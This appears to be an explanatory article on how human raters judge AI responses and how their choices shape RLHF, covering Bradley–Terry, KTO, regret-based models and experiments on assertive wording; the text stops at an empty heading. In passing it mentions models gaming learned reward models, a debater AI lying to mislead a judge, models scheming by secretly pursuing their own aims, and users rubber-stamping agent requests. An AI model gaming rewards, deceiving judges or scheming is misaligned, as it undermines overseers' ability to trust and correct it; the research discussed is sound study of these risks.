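# How people judge AI responses: methods from cognitive science, linguistics and social science

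## How people's judgements of AI responses become training data

Companies that build AI systems train and test them partly on people's judgements of what the systems write. Most commonly, a person reads a prompt and two responses and picks the better one. Some of these raters are paid through data companies, and others are ordinary users who click a thumb icon under a response. Their combined judgements influence how a model such as ChatGPT or Claude answers everyone else. Psychologists, linguists and survey researchers have long studied why people choose and answer as they do, and since 2019 a small group of researchers has argued that AI developers need this knowledge.

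### One judgement, from the rater to the model

A language model starts out as a predictor of text. In an example from *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical book on training, a model asked for the capital of Italy at this stage may well continue with another quiz question, because quiz questions tend to appear together. Post-training turns this predictor into an assistant. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate good example answers. Raters then judge the model's responses.

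Suppose a user asks why their bread came out flat, and the model writes two responses. One names the most likely cause in two sentences, while the other praises the baker's effort and then lists six possible causes. A rater picks the longer one. The preference data now include the prompt, both responses and which one the rater chose, but usually not whether the rater hesitated or read to the end. The data also don't show how strong the preference was. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, notes that pairwise comparison is simple but may hide this.

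The developer next trains a reward model on many such choices. This is often a copy of the fine-tuned language model with its output layer replaced by one that returns a single number, the response's score. *FLOORA* (2026), a model for architectural design, uses a reward model built this way. Training adjusts the reward model so that chosen responses tend to score higher than rejected ones. The Bradley–Terry formula converts the difference between two scores into the probability that a rater prefers one response to the other. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, describes training the reward model as inferring a hidden reward function from noisy and possibly conflicting preferences. The trained model estimates what raters would choose and can score any response, including responses to prompts that no rater saw.

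In the last stage the language model writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring kinds of response more probable. Left alone, this process can push the model towards strange text that happens to score well, so developers usually subtract a penalty for straying too far from the starting point. Training then looks for the model π that maximises

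E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here r(x, y) is the reward model's score for response y to prompt x, and E is the average over prompts and over the responses that π gives. The starting model is π₀, KL measures how much the two models' probabilities differ, and the developer sets β to control how heavily that difference is penalized. Raters influence π only through r. If raters have tended to pick responses that open with praise, r may score praise highly on questions about tax or chest pain as well as on questions about bread.

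This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It became standard after OpenAI's InstructGPT in 2022, when people preferred the responses of models tuned this way to those of much larger models without the tuning. Developers usually repeat the procedure with new preference data and new reward models. Other methods shorten the procedure. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model on the chosen and rejected responses without a separate reward model, and Constitutional AI has a model judge responses against principles that people have written.

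People's judgements can influence models built by teams that didn't collect them. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open training recipe, includes an RLHF stage that used 75,815 prompts from a public preference dataset but none of the human choices that came with them. All the scores came from a reward model that another team had published. Whatever judgements shaped that reward model therefore also shaped Rufus-Air, although the Rufus-Air team collected none of its own.

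### Three assumptions

RLHF gives sensible results only if the rater has a preference between the two responses, the rating task captures that preference, and combining many raters' choices recovers the signal the developer wants. Each condition can fail separately.

A rater who sees two equally good explanations of a tax rule still has to choose one. Survey researchers use the term "non-attitudes" for the answers people give on matters where they have no opinion, and psychologists have found that people often construct a preference while answering. In both cases, the choice goes into the dataset even though the rater might not make it again another day.

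Raters' choices can fail to reflect even their firm preferences. For example, a rater who cares most about correct code but cannot run the two programs being compared might pick the one with the tidier layout and the more confident explanation. A reward model trained on such choices learns to score programs on tidiness rather than correctness.

Raters' judgements are usually combined in the hope that their errors will cancel, which happens only under certain conditions. If eleven raters judge independently and each is right 60% of the time, their majority is right about 75% of the time. But if each is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right about 25% of the time, and adding raters makes it less accurate. Errors that raters share, such as a preference for longer responses, do not cancel. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), a study of safety testing for mental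 health systems, points out that training, safety classifiers and benchmarks all depend on the assumption that pooled judgements give a valid signal. It cites a review of major RLHF papers, which found that most methodology sections gave no statistics on rater agreement.

A rater's choice is recorded in the same way whether the rater chose at random, misread something or thought carefully. To tell these cases apart, researchers need more evidence about the rater or the task, and different fields collect different kinds.

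Cognitive scientists study how people perceive, remember, reason and decide. Their work can explain how raters choose between two responses, including the shortcuts they take when they are tired or don't know the subject well. Psycholinguists study how people process language moment by moment, which is relevant to what a rater took in before choosing. Computational linguists use computers to analyse large bodies of text, and can find which features of wording are associated with being chosen across thousands of pairs of responses. Survey researchers study how answers depend on the wording, order and format of questions and on how respondents are selected. A rating task is in effect a very short survey, so their methods apply both to the task and to whom the raters represent.

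### The call for social scientists

Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell, then at OpenAI, made the case in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019). Human values are too complicated to write down as rules, they argued, so developers will ask people a great many questions and train a model on the answers. If people answered reliably and accurately, only the machine learning would remain uncertain. Irving and Askell gave four reasons to expect otherwise:

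- People have biases, and direct questions mostly draw out fast, intuitive judgement.
- They lack knowledge. Deciding whether an injury amounts to malpractice takes both medicine and law.
- Some questions, such as the design of the best transit system, need more thinking than a person can do.
- Some answers are correct only within a particular community, as with how much of a loan of trust one ought to return in an economic game.

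They expected the difficulty to grow as systems became more capable, since a capable model can produce plausible-sounding answers with errors that are hard to spot. Training on human judgements may give a model no measure of truth other than which answers people call best.

In *AI safety needs social scientists*, Irving and Askell proposed studying the human side of AI safety without waiting for better AI, by running experiments in which people play all the roles. Their main example was debate, where two systems argue for opposite answers and a person picks the winner. In one of their informal trials, on a question in theoretical computer science, the lay judge believed the debater who was lying. The judge had misunderstood the question, and the honest debater never noticed. Their seven questions for social scientists included how well untrained people judge, whether skill at judging carries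 over from one subject to another, whether training improves it, and whether groups do better than individuals. OpenAI's notice of the paper advertised full-time posts for social science researchers.

Five years later, Bridgers, Jain and colleagues (2024) worked on a more practical version of the problem, which was how AI systems could help raters. An AI can assist the rater directly, or people and AI systems can rate separately and the designer uses whichever is likely to do better on each item. The hard parts are knowing whose judgement to trust and keeping raters from relying on the AI too much or too little. They saw these as questions for cognitive science, psychology and related fields rather than for machine learning.

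The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, turned the call into a list of research problems in 2025. In the part of its *Cognitive Science* agenda on systematic human error, a model produces text, code or actions whose quality is knowable in principle. Raters who know less than the model state which outputs they prefer, and those preferences become its training data. The problem is how to design this process so that it produces a good model despite the raters' errors. Researchers might weight each choice by the rater's confidence, let raters talk before they choose, or give them longer to think, although slower raters produce less data. AISI also calls for studies with human participants of scalable oversight, meaning methods intended to let people correctly judge the work of systems that know more than they do.

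The Alignment Project, a funding programme that AISI set up, launched in July 2025 with just over £15 million. By the time AISI published *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the fund had grown to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, and AISI had picked 60 projects from more than 800 applications. The funded fields include cognitive science, mathematics, learning theory and economics, but it is hard to tell how much of the money went to studying raters. None of the three projects that AISI describes at length is a study of how raters judge.

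The fullest statement of the argument so far is a 2026 paper by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, *AI alignment is a human problem*. Human judgement enters at every stage, they write, from curating training data and learning from preferences to auditing finished systems and watching over them at work, and yet its cognitive and social properties remain under-examined. They name five bottlenecks in human supervision. In terms of a rater's job, these come to roughly the following:

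- Biased and context-sensitive judgement: the same response can look better or worse depending on what appears beside it.
- Plural and contested values: raters disagree about what a good response is, and greater care does not make the disagreement go away.
- Limited attention and throughput: people tire, and they read far more slowly than models write.
- Limited counterfactual reasoning: it is hard to judge an action against what would have happened without it.
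- Expertise-limited verification: a rater cannot check a proof or a program that is beyond them.

People's judgements depend on context, which is a problem for the assumption that the task captures their preferences. People also disagree about values, so it is harder to assume that their judgements can be combined. Limits on their attention, counterfactual reasoning and expertise matter more as models take on longer and harder work.

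In the same year, *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment* (Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues) proposed a half-day workshop for the annual meeting of the Cognitive Science Society. One of the workshop's four organising questions was what human feedback signals measure. The proposal mentions three known distortions: irrelevant alternatives shift people's preferences, anchors skew their numerical estimates, and people stop searching once they find something good enough. The organisers say that researchers have rarely applied this literature to judgements of open-ended text, and that cognitive science has so far had a limited role in how developers build frontier systems.

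That last remark is notable because it came seven years after the first call. The people making these calls are also closely connected. Irving co-wrote both the 2019 paper and the 2026 one, AISI's agenda cites the 2019 paper as its inspiration, and two of the workshop's five organisers work at AISI. Their agreement is not independent confirmation, so the case has to rest on evidence from experiments with raters.

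### Whether human feedback still matters

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program judges the model's answers instead of a person. It compares the answer to a maths problem with the known solution, or runs the code. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) observes that this removes the learned reward model, which the model in training could game. It cites DeepSeek-R1, which developed long chains of reasoning and learned to check its own work under such rewards. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that Mellum 2's developers chose verifiable rewards over RLHF for the final training stage because every prompt they used had an unambiguous automatic check, so they did not need a reward model whose noise could swamp the signal. Where no such check exists, a language model can replace the human rater and judge many more responses.

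The Mellum team's reason also shows the limit of the approach, since no program can establish whether a letter of condolence is kind or whether a model was right to refuse a request. FLOORA's developers could verify some properties of a layout, but they still added a reward model trained on preferences. An AI judge has to get its standard from people's past choices or from principles that people wrote. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) argues that reward models, preference data and written principles all move the problem into the specification, which may itself miss what people intended. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) extends the old complaint about RLHF, that it is unclear whose feedback counts, to Constitutional AI.

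People remain hardest to replace in safety training, personalisation and evaluation. Classifiers that screen for harmful content rely on human judgements, as do benchmarks and red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour. Users are best placed to say whether a response suits them. People would still have judgements to make even under a plan to hand safety research to AI systems. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) gives the example of deciding how much one experiment reveals about whether a model is scheming, meaning secretly pursuing its own aims. Breaking this question into smaller ones helps only if people judge the smaller ones better, and experts may still disagree about some of them.

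Poor judgements can also become training data. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) describe users who approve one request after another from an AI agent until they stop paying attention to what they approve. Developers can train on such interactions, and Mitchell and colleagues warn of a loop in which the next system learns from poor oversight. This is a position paper, and they have not measured whether the loop occurs.

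The objection holds for mathematics and code, and training probably uses fewer human choices per unit as a result. The remaining choices are more important to get right, because a single reward model or AI judge now reproduces its raters' habits in a very large number of responses, sometimes across several unrelated systems.

It is difficult to establish how much the leading laboratories relied on human preference data in 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) says that the company engages workers through data platforms to select preferred responses, evaluate safety and carry out adversarial testing, and that post-training aims at the values in a written constitution. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), a disclosure under European Union rules, lists preference data used during reinforcement learning but does not separate people's preferences from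 those of AI judges. It adds that chats on which users leave feedback may be used for training. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that vendors and experienced professionals created data, and that the company may train on people's use of ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex, subject to their settings. It does not mention preference data, but this is weak evidence either way because the form has no field for them. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* states that most providers depend heavily on RLHF but criticises how little they disclose. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has published how many human choices between responses went into its model.

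## Mathematical models of how a rater chooses between two responses

The Bradley–Terry formula, which links a reward model's scores to raters' choices, comes from work by psychologists and statisticians between the 1920s and 1950s. It treats the rater as someone who tends to pick the better response but makes random mistakes.

### From noisy values to the Bradley–Terry formula

In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed that the value a person places on an option varies each time they consider it. Option A's value is an average level rA plus random noise, and option B's is rB plus random noise. To compare them, the person draws a value for each and picks the higher. The noise rarely reverses the order if rA is far above rB, but it often does if the two are close, so the same person may answer differently on another day.

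R. Duncan Luce reached a similar result in 1959 by assuming that people choose an option with a probability proportional to its value. An option worth 3 then beats an option worth 1 three times out of four:

P(A over B) = vA / (vA + vB)

These values must be positive, while a score can be negative. Writing each value as v = exp(βr) solves this, and dividing top and bottom by exp(βrA) gives

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(rA − rB)))

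Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the formula for two options in 1952 to turn comparisons into scores. Thurstone's account leads to the same formula if the noise follows the Gumbel distribution, a slightly lopsided bell curve. With the ordinary bell curve, the results are almost the same.

The parameter β describes how reliably the rater picks the response with the higher score. (It is unrelated to the β that weights the penalty in the RLHF objective.) At β = 0 the rater is tossing a coin, and as β grows the rater comes closer to always picking the better response. The formula gives these probabilities of choosing the better one:

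| Gap between the scores | β = 0.5 | β = 1 | β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 56% | 62% | 73% |
| 1 | 62% | 73% | 88% |
| 2 | 73% | 88% | 98% |

The same percentages recur along the diagonals because only the product of β and the gap matters. A careful rater who sees a small difference can therefore make the same choices as a careless rater who sees a large one. Developers usually set β to 1 for everyone, so the gaps between scores reflect both how different the responses seem to raters and how careful the raters are.

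### Testing the formula with three responses

Bradley–Terry gives each response a single score, so researchers can test whether the results for different pairs are consistent. Suppose raters prefer A to B 70% of the time and B to C 70% of the time. Each preference has odds of 7 to 3. The model multiplies these odds, so it predicts that raters will prefer A to C by 49 to 9, or 84.5% of the time. If they choose A over C only 75% of the time, no three scores can fit all the results.

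Thurstone's version with normally distributed noise predicts 85.3%, so this test could refute both theories but would rarely distinguish between them. It also needs a lot of data, because with 100 choices between A and C, the margin of error is about 7 percentage points. Pooling raters who differ can also produce results that don't fit the formula, even if each rater follows it.

A rater might prefer A to B for its accuracy, B to C for its clarity and C to A for its tone, and no single scale can represent those preferences. In *Lecture 8* of a course on RLHF, Lambert reviews the axioms that economists use to justify giving each option one number, such as transitivity. He argues that raters satisfy essentially none of them, because their preferences drift during and after labelling, depend on framing, and reduce many qualities to one number. These are reasons to doubt the models, but they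 don't show how often raters violate the axioms, and a model that is wrong in this sense can still predict most choices well.

### Context effects

Luce's rule also implies that adding a third option cannot change the odds between the first two. If raters split evenly between A and B, and a new response C attracts 10% of the choices, A and B should get 45% each.

Consumer psychologists have repeatedly found that adding a third option can change how people choose between the first two. In the decoy effect, adding an option C that is clearly worse than A but not clearly worse than B makes A more popular. Suppose A is a short, accurate answer and B is a longer one with more examples. If C is as short as A but contains an error, A is clearly better than C, and some raters who would have picked B may switch to A. In the compromise effect, an option becomes more popular when it lies between two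 extremes, as a medium-length answer might when shown with a terse one and an essay.

This can also affect data recorded as pairs, because some developers ask raters to rank several responses and then split the ranking into pairs. A ranking of four yields six pairs, each of which enters the data as if the rater had seen only those two responses. Image generators often have users pick one picture from several. Responses from earlier in a session could also act as a third option.

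There is little direct evidence on how strong these effects are for AI responses. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) list decoy effects, anchoring and item order among the biases that can alter preferences, but they cite research on recommender systems and do not test decoy effects. Long texts differ in many ways at once, so a rater may find it harder to notice that one response is a worse version of another.

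### Prospect theory and KTO

Under Bradley–Terry, a one-point improvement matters as much as a one-point decline. Prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979 and extended in 1992, says that people judge an outcome by its distance from a reference point, and that losses weigh more than gains of the same size. In experiments with money gambles, the value of a typical person's gain or loss of z dollars was

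v = z^0.88 for a gain, and v = −2.25 · z^0.88 for a loss

A bet with an 80% chance of winning $100 and a 20% chance of losing $100 has an average payoff of $60. Under the formula, the win is worth 57.5 and the loss −129.5, which average 20.1 when weighted by their probabilities. A certain gain of about $30 has the same value, so a typical person should be willing to swap the bet for $30. For a rater, the reference point might be the quality they have come to expect. A mistake from a usually reliable assistant would then count for more than an equally large improvement.

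Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, built a training method on this idea, called Kahneman–Tversky Optimization. It doesn't need pairs. Each example is one response with a label of desirable or undesirable, which a thumbs-up button can supply. The method replaces dollars with r, the logarithm of how much more probable the response has become since training began. The reference point z₀ is the average of r over the responses that the model would now give. Training then maximises the average value of the examples:

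value of a desirable response = λD · σ(s(r − z₀))

value of an undesirable response = λU · σ(s(z₀ − r))

Here σ is the same S-shaped curve as in Bradley–Terry, s sets its steepness, and λD and λU weight the two kinds of example. The curve replaces Kahneman and Tversky's power function, which made training numerically unstable.

KTO matched or beat DPO, which trains directly on pairs, on models of 1 to 30 billion parameters. On a benchmark of school maths problems, switching from DPO to KTO with the same data raised accuracy from 40.0% to 53.5%. A 7-billion-parameter model trained with KTO still did better than with DPO after the researchers threw away 90% of the desirable examples. GPT-4 made most of the judgements of open-ended responses, and all the models are now old.

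These results are weaker evidence about raters than the method's name suggests. Ethayarajh and colleagues set λD and λU equal by default, which removes loss aversion. Human-like loss aversion would make λU about 2.25 times λD. When they made λU twice λD, accuracy on a set of hard reasoning tasks fell from 52.6% to 30.5%, and maths accuracy fell too, although code generation improved slightly. Removing the reference point lowered scores on the reasoning and maths benchmarks by about 4 points each, and replacing the S-curve with a straight line reduced reasoning accuracy to 6.1%.

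The S-curve may help because it is flat at both ends, so an example that strongly contradicts what the model has learned barely affects training, and many such examples are mislabelled. This explanation, which Ethayarajh and colleagues give, does not depend on prospect theory. They also write that people's value function for text is almost certainly different from the one for money.

KTO also left out prospect theory's account of how people perceive probability. People tend to overestimate the chance of extreme outcomes and underestimate that of ordinary ones. Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh (2025) add this distortion in *Humanline*. They use it to explain why training on a model's own fresh responses usually works better than training on a fixed collection from elsewhere. In their account, the fresh responses are closer to what people perceive the model as likely to produce. They also prove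 that clipping, a standard way to limit how much each training step can change the model, is a special case of the distortion.

The method changes an existing training algorithm in two ways. Every few steps, it replaces the comparison model with a recent copy of the model being trained. It also clips the probability ratio of each token (a word or part of a word) before computing the loss. In instruction-following tests, an 8-billion-parameter model trained on fresh responses had win rates 1.3 to 1.6 times those of one trained on fixed data. With the two changes, training on fixed data worked as well as training on fresh responses if the data were good, and one version trained more than six times faster.

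The experiments involved no human raters. A reward model scored the training responses, and GPT-4.1 judged the results. Most of the gain came from updating the comparison model. The method also helped on maths problems, where a program checks the answer and human perception of probability seems irrelevant. More stable training could explain both findings. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that measuring the distortion over so many possible outputs is intractable, so they assumed that the distortion found with money carries over to AI responses.

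### Judging decisions by regret

Raters sometimes judge a stretch of behaviour, such as a clip of a robot or several steps by an AI agent. Researchers usually assume that raters compare the total reward within each clip. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) gives a case where this seems wrong. In one clip, a car speeds towards a brick wall but has not hit it yet. In the other, a car escapes the same kind of crash with a scrape. Only the scrape reduces the reward within its clip, so a rater who adds up rewards would prefer the car that is about to crash.

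Knox and colleagues propose that people judge regret instead, meaning how far the decisions fall short of the best available ones. Without randomness,

regret = V(start) − [reward during the clip + V(end)]

where V is the most reward obtainable from that point on. Suppose each step costs 1 and the goal is ten steps away. Two steps towards it leave V at −8, and the regret is −10 − (−2 − 8) = 0. Two steps in the wrong direction leave V at −12 and give a regret of 4. The reward within both clips is −2, so a rater who looked only at that would be indifferent. The probability of each choice still follows the logistic formula, with differences in regret in place of differences in reward.

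Knox and colleagues collected people's preferences between clips of a grid-based game. Their regret model predicted the choices better than total reward did, and the behaviour learned from it fitted people's interests better. But the regret model assumes that raters can recognise a good decision, which is less likely when they know little about the subject.

The two models make the same predictions for a single response to a single prompt, as they do whenever two clips start from the same point, finish the task and involve no randomness. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) also notes that the main RLHF method for language models follows from either one. The models' predictions differ in longer conversations, where a clarifying question may do nothing for the user in that turn but lead to a much better answer in the next. A rater who judges by regret would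 give the question credit for that.

### What counts as a rational preference

The regret model assumes that the AI system will act perfectly after the clip ends. In their June 2025 paper, Dandekar and colleagues ask whether a rational rater should assume this. In their example, one car takes a short road along a cliff and another takes a longer road inland. The cliff road is better for a perfect driver, but if the trained system will be an imperfect driver, a rater who prefers the cliff road is training it to take a route where it could fall off.

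They therefore replace the perfect agent in the regret formula with the agent that the rater believes the system will become after training. They define the ideal belief as the one whose resulting preferences produce the best achievable system. They prove that if a rater's estimate of an action's long-run value differs from the ideal by δ, the trained system loses at most δ/(1 − γ), where γ is the weight given to each later step relative to the one before. With γ = 0.9, an error of 1 can lead to a loss of up to 10. The proof covers simple cases in which raters make no random mistakes and training satisfies every preference.

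A simulation on a 7-by-7 grid with cliffs varied how often the agent moved at random and how often the simulated rater thought it did. When the agent made half its choices at random, a rater who knew this produced an average return of −7.4, compared with −8.5 for a rater who believed the agent was perfect. Accurate beliefs usually gave the best result, but when the agent made 10% of its choices at random, the rater who assumed it was perfect did better than the one who knew the true rate.

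Dandekar and colleagues also ran an experiment in which people compared 15 pairs of driving videos. In each pair, one video showed faster driving and the other showed more cautious driving. Beforehand, one group watched the car drive well, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a control group saw neither. Participants who had seen the crash chose the cautious video more often than those who had seen good driving (p = 0.015), although the effect was small and neither group differed significantly from the control group. The researchers analysed 46 people per group out of 259 recruited, and only the answers given with extreme confidence. They suggest telling raters about a system's known limits or showing them its current behaviour.

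### Why more data does not correct a wrong model

More choices reduce sampling error, but they don't correct a mistake in the formula that converts choices into scores. Suppose raters compare two responses to a cooking question and two to a medical question, and in each pair one response is 2 points better. Raters know about cooking and choose with β = 1, so they pick the better response 88% of the time. On the medical question their β is 0.25, and they pick it 62% of the time. A developer who assumes β = 1 for both questions will infer a gap of 0.5 points from the 62%. A million more choices would make the 62% more precise but leave the inferred gap at 0.5. The reward for improving medical responses is then a quarter of what it should be, so the penalty for moving away from the starting model outweighs it more easily.

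A bias that raters share can also reverse the estimated order of two responses. If raters pick the worse response three times out of four, the formula with β = 1 scores it 1.1 points higher than the better one. Halving β doubles that lead, and no positive β puts the better response ahead.

Some information can't be recovered from choices, however many are collected. A rater who never makes a mistake will pick the better response whether the gap is 0.1 or 10, so the choices show which response is better but not by how much. Knox and colleagues prove that under the total-reward model, even unlimited data may fail to recover a suitable reward when raters make no mistakes, when clips are one step long, or when paths can differ in length. Unlimited data are enough when preferences are based on regret.

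Using the wrong model does not always do much harm. In *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) studied what happens when raters judge regret but the developer assumes they judge total reward. The algorithm then learns roughly how far each action falls short of the best one, and treats this as the reward. If it learns this exactly, the best behaviour remains the best. Small errors can cause trouble if they push an action's score above zero, the correct score for the best action, because an agent may then repeat a loop of actions to collect the extra reward. When this is prevented, the usual method of assuming total reward performs decently, which may partly explain why it has worked so well in practice.

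### Lowering β where bias is likely

A proposal from May 2026 tries to correct for bias inside the Bradley–Terry formula. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, give each choice its own β. An LLM judge reads the prompt, the responses and the choice, and estimates the probability D that a cognitive bias influenced it. Then

β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(θ − D)))

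In the larger of the two experiments, k was 30 and θ was 0.40. With these values, a choice with D = 0.3 gets a β of 0.95, while one with D = 0.5 gets 0.05. This nearly deletes the choices that the judge treats as suspect.

The researchers tested it on multiple-choice questions about known biases. One is the Linda problem, where people read about a politically active woman and tend to think she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. This is impossible, because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. The researchers paired the least biased answer to each question with a biased one, and recorded the biased answer as preferred in three out of every four choices. They then trained a reward model on these choices and used it to train a 7-billion-parameter language model.

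| Model | Unbiased answers on 2,900 test questions |
|---|---|
| Before training | 42.4% |
| Trained with β = 1 for every choice | 1.8% |
| Trained with β varying by choice | 67.6% |

Other fixed values of β did about as badly as β = 1, as expected. With three biased choices to one unbiased choice, the unbiased answer gets the higher score only if the β for the unbiased choice is more than three times the β for the biased ones. In the smaller experiment, the method had no effect when β depended only on whether the question was likely to provoke bias, and not on the judge's assessment of the choice itself.

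Horter and colleagues simulated the biased choices instead of collecting them from people, and their task was much narrower than judging open-ended responses. The method worked where the judge could recognise the bias. For 21 bias types on which the judge was more than 85% accurate, results improved by over 80 points compared with fixed β. For four on which the judge was close to guessing, results improved by 1 point at most. Most of the improvement may therefore come from the judge's knowledge. The researchers compared their method with fixed and random values of β, but they did not compare it with training directly on the judge's own choices, which would have shown whether the raters' data added anything.

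### What theory alone cannot show

If 62% of raters' choices go to one response, the two responses' scores may be close or the raters may be unreliable. The formula fits both explanations equally well, and collecting more choices between the same two responses cannot show which is right. Researchers can ask the same raters again, or record how long they take to choose. Drift-diffusion models use these times to estimate how strong a preference is. If raters keep choosing longer responses, researchers can test the effect of length by varying it while keeping the content the same.

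The size of each effect in people judging AI responses also has to be measured. Kahneman and Tversky's figure of 2.25 for loss aversion comes from money gambles, and neither KTO nor Humanline measured it in people reading AI responses. Participants in the studies by Knox and Dandekar judged a grid game and driving videos.

Even with good measurements, someone has to decide which departures from the formula are mistakes. Horter and colleagues assume that people have true preferences which bias obscures, and they acknowledge that letting an AI judge override people's choices risks being paternalistic. Overriding a rater is easy to defend on the Linda problem, which has a correct answer, but harder when a rater prefers the response that praises their baking, because they may simply like being encouraged.

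## Experiments that vary how a response is worded

Raters who choose confident responses may be reacting to the confidence itself or to something that often comes with it, such as knowledge. To find out which, researchers can write versions of a response that differ in tone, complexity or length and show them to different raters. If the facts are the same in every version, the wording explains any difference in the ratings.

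Psycholinguists use this design to compare how people read sentences that differ in a single respect, and researchers who study language attitudes use it too. In a Montreal experiment published in 1960, the psychologist Wallace Lambert and his colleagues recorded bilingual speakers reading a passage in English and in French. Listeners didn't know they were hearing the same people twice, and they rated the speakers as more intelligent in English.

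### Why wording might matter

The philosopher Paul Grice argued that people understand each other by assuming that speakers cooperate. He described four maxims that cooperative speakers follow: give as much information as the listener needs and no more, say only what you have evidence for, be relevant, and be clear. Listeners use these maxims to infer what a speaker has left unsaid. If a colleague says that a meeting "might" be at three, you conclude that she isn't sure, because if she were, she would have said that it is at three. Likewise, a rater may assume that a statement made without hedging is supported by good evidence.

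This inference is sound only if the writer hedges when unsure, and language models often don't. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), 75.3% of the models' wrong answers contained no hedge. Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and unhedged ones 40.2%, so the hedges carried some information. But a reader shown one right and one wrong answer, and judging only by how much each was hedged, would pick the right one about 56% of the time.

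Psychologists use the term "processing fluency" for how easily people take something in, and people can mistake that ease for a sign of truth. In a 1999 experiment by Rolf Reber and Norbert Schwarz, people judged statements true slightly more often when the colour of the print made them easy to read. People might also be more likely to believe an AI response that is smooth and well organised.

People also infer competence from style. Shiri Lev-Ari and Boaz Keysar found in 2010 that listeners believe speakers less when they have a foreign accent. A rater might similarly take technical vocabulary as a sign of expertise. But it could also have the opposite effect, because difficult words slow readers down. Daniel Oppenheimer found in 2006 that readers judged a writer to be less intelligent when Oppenheimer replaced simple words in the text with longer ones. It is therefore easier to predict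 how raters will respond to confidence than to complexity.

### Errors that raters miss in assertive responses

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, ran what seems to be the first careful test with AI responses. They started from ten errors that a response to almost any prompt should avoid, drawing partly on Grice's maxims:

- harmful or offensive content
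- bad grammar or spelling
- acting like a person, or offering to do things a chatbot can't do
- repetition
- refusing a reasonable request
- ignoring instructions about format or length
- irrelevant material
- factual errors
- misrepresenting information given in the prompt
- self-contradiction

One group of crowdworkers marked which errors each of 900 texts contained, and a separate group rated the texts' overall quality from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important. The texts were news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, most written by four language models and the rest by people. The groups had to be separate because looking for errors changes what people value. When the error-checkers also gave overall scores, those scores followed the errors more closely. Refusals reduced the overall score most, while factual errors and misrepresentations of the prompt reduced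 it much less.

As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues included some responses that the same model had written for a different prompt. Raters scored the mismatched response lower more than 97% of the time. But they also reported more factual errors and self-contradictions in these responses, although the instructions told them to judge facts regardless of the prompt, and whether a text contradicts itself doesn't depend on the prompt either. Their poor overall impression seems to have affected their specific judgements, which psychologists call a halo effect. Developers who ask for separate scores on accuracy, relevance and style may therefore get scores that all reflect the rater's overall opinion.

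In the second experiment, the researchers added hidden instructions to the prompts. One told the model to answer cautiously and uncertainly, as if it didn't know the topic, and another told it to answer with authority. Two more asked for simple language suitable for a child or for complex, technical language. A third group of raters confirmed that the instructions had changed the responses as intended. Hosking and colleagues also checked 300 examples for each error type themselves, to estimate how many errors the responses really contained. Leaving out refusals, the rates of factual error were as follows:

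| Hidden instruction | Raters reported an error | Hosking and colleagues found an error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Less assertive | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| More assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Simpler | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| More complex | 4.4% | 18.6% |

Raters reported the fewest errors in assertive responses and the most in cautious ones, although the researchers found about twice as many errors in the assertive responses as in the cautious ones. In every version, raters reported fewer errors than the researchers found. Their count was lower by less than half for cautious responses and by about nine-tenths for assertive ones. Complexity made little difference to how many factual errors raters reported, which gives little support to either of the two predictions about it.

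Raters were instructed to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, but they earned only £0.60 for each pair of responses. At the median pay of just over £13 an hour, that works out to less than three minutes to read both responses and check them for seven kinds of error, which gave raters good reason to rely on tone.

Rated quality had a correlation of 0.68 with assertiveness and 0.53 with complexity. The correlation with assertiveness could mean that assertive responses seem better, or that good responses seem more assertive. The question's wording may also have raised it. Raters were asked how "assertive and persuasive" each response was, and they are likely to think a response is good if it persuades them.

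If raters reward assertiveness, RLHF should increase it. Llama 2, which Meta trained with RLHF, was more assertive than the other models at the same level of rated quality. Hosking and colleagues call this result preliminary because the models also differed in other ways.

The researchers who judged how many errors each version contained had also designed the study, so they weren't neutral. If they divided their 300 examples evenly among the five versions, each percentage in the last column comes from about 60 responses, and the difference between 12.5% and 24.6% is only seven or eight responses. It is therefore fairly clear that raters missed more errors in assertive text, but less clear that the assertive text contained more errors. All the models date from 2023 or earlier, and their errors may have been easier to find than those of current models.

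The hidden instructions also changed what the responses said. Cautious responses were shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong, and the model refused 24% of requests, compared with 3.5% without an instruction. Researchers can reduce this problem by rewriting a finished text. In *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (2026), language models rewrote each of several thousand consumer complaints in 36 styles associated with different ages, regions, education levels and incomes. They were told to preserve every fact. The judges were also language models, but the same method would work with human raters.

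### Changing the tone without changing the content

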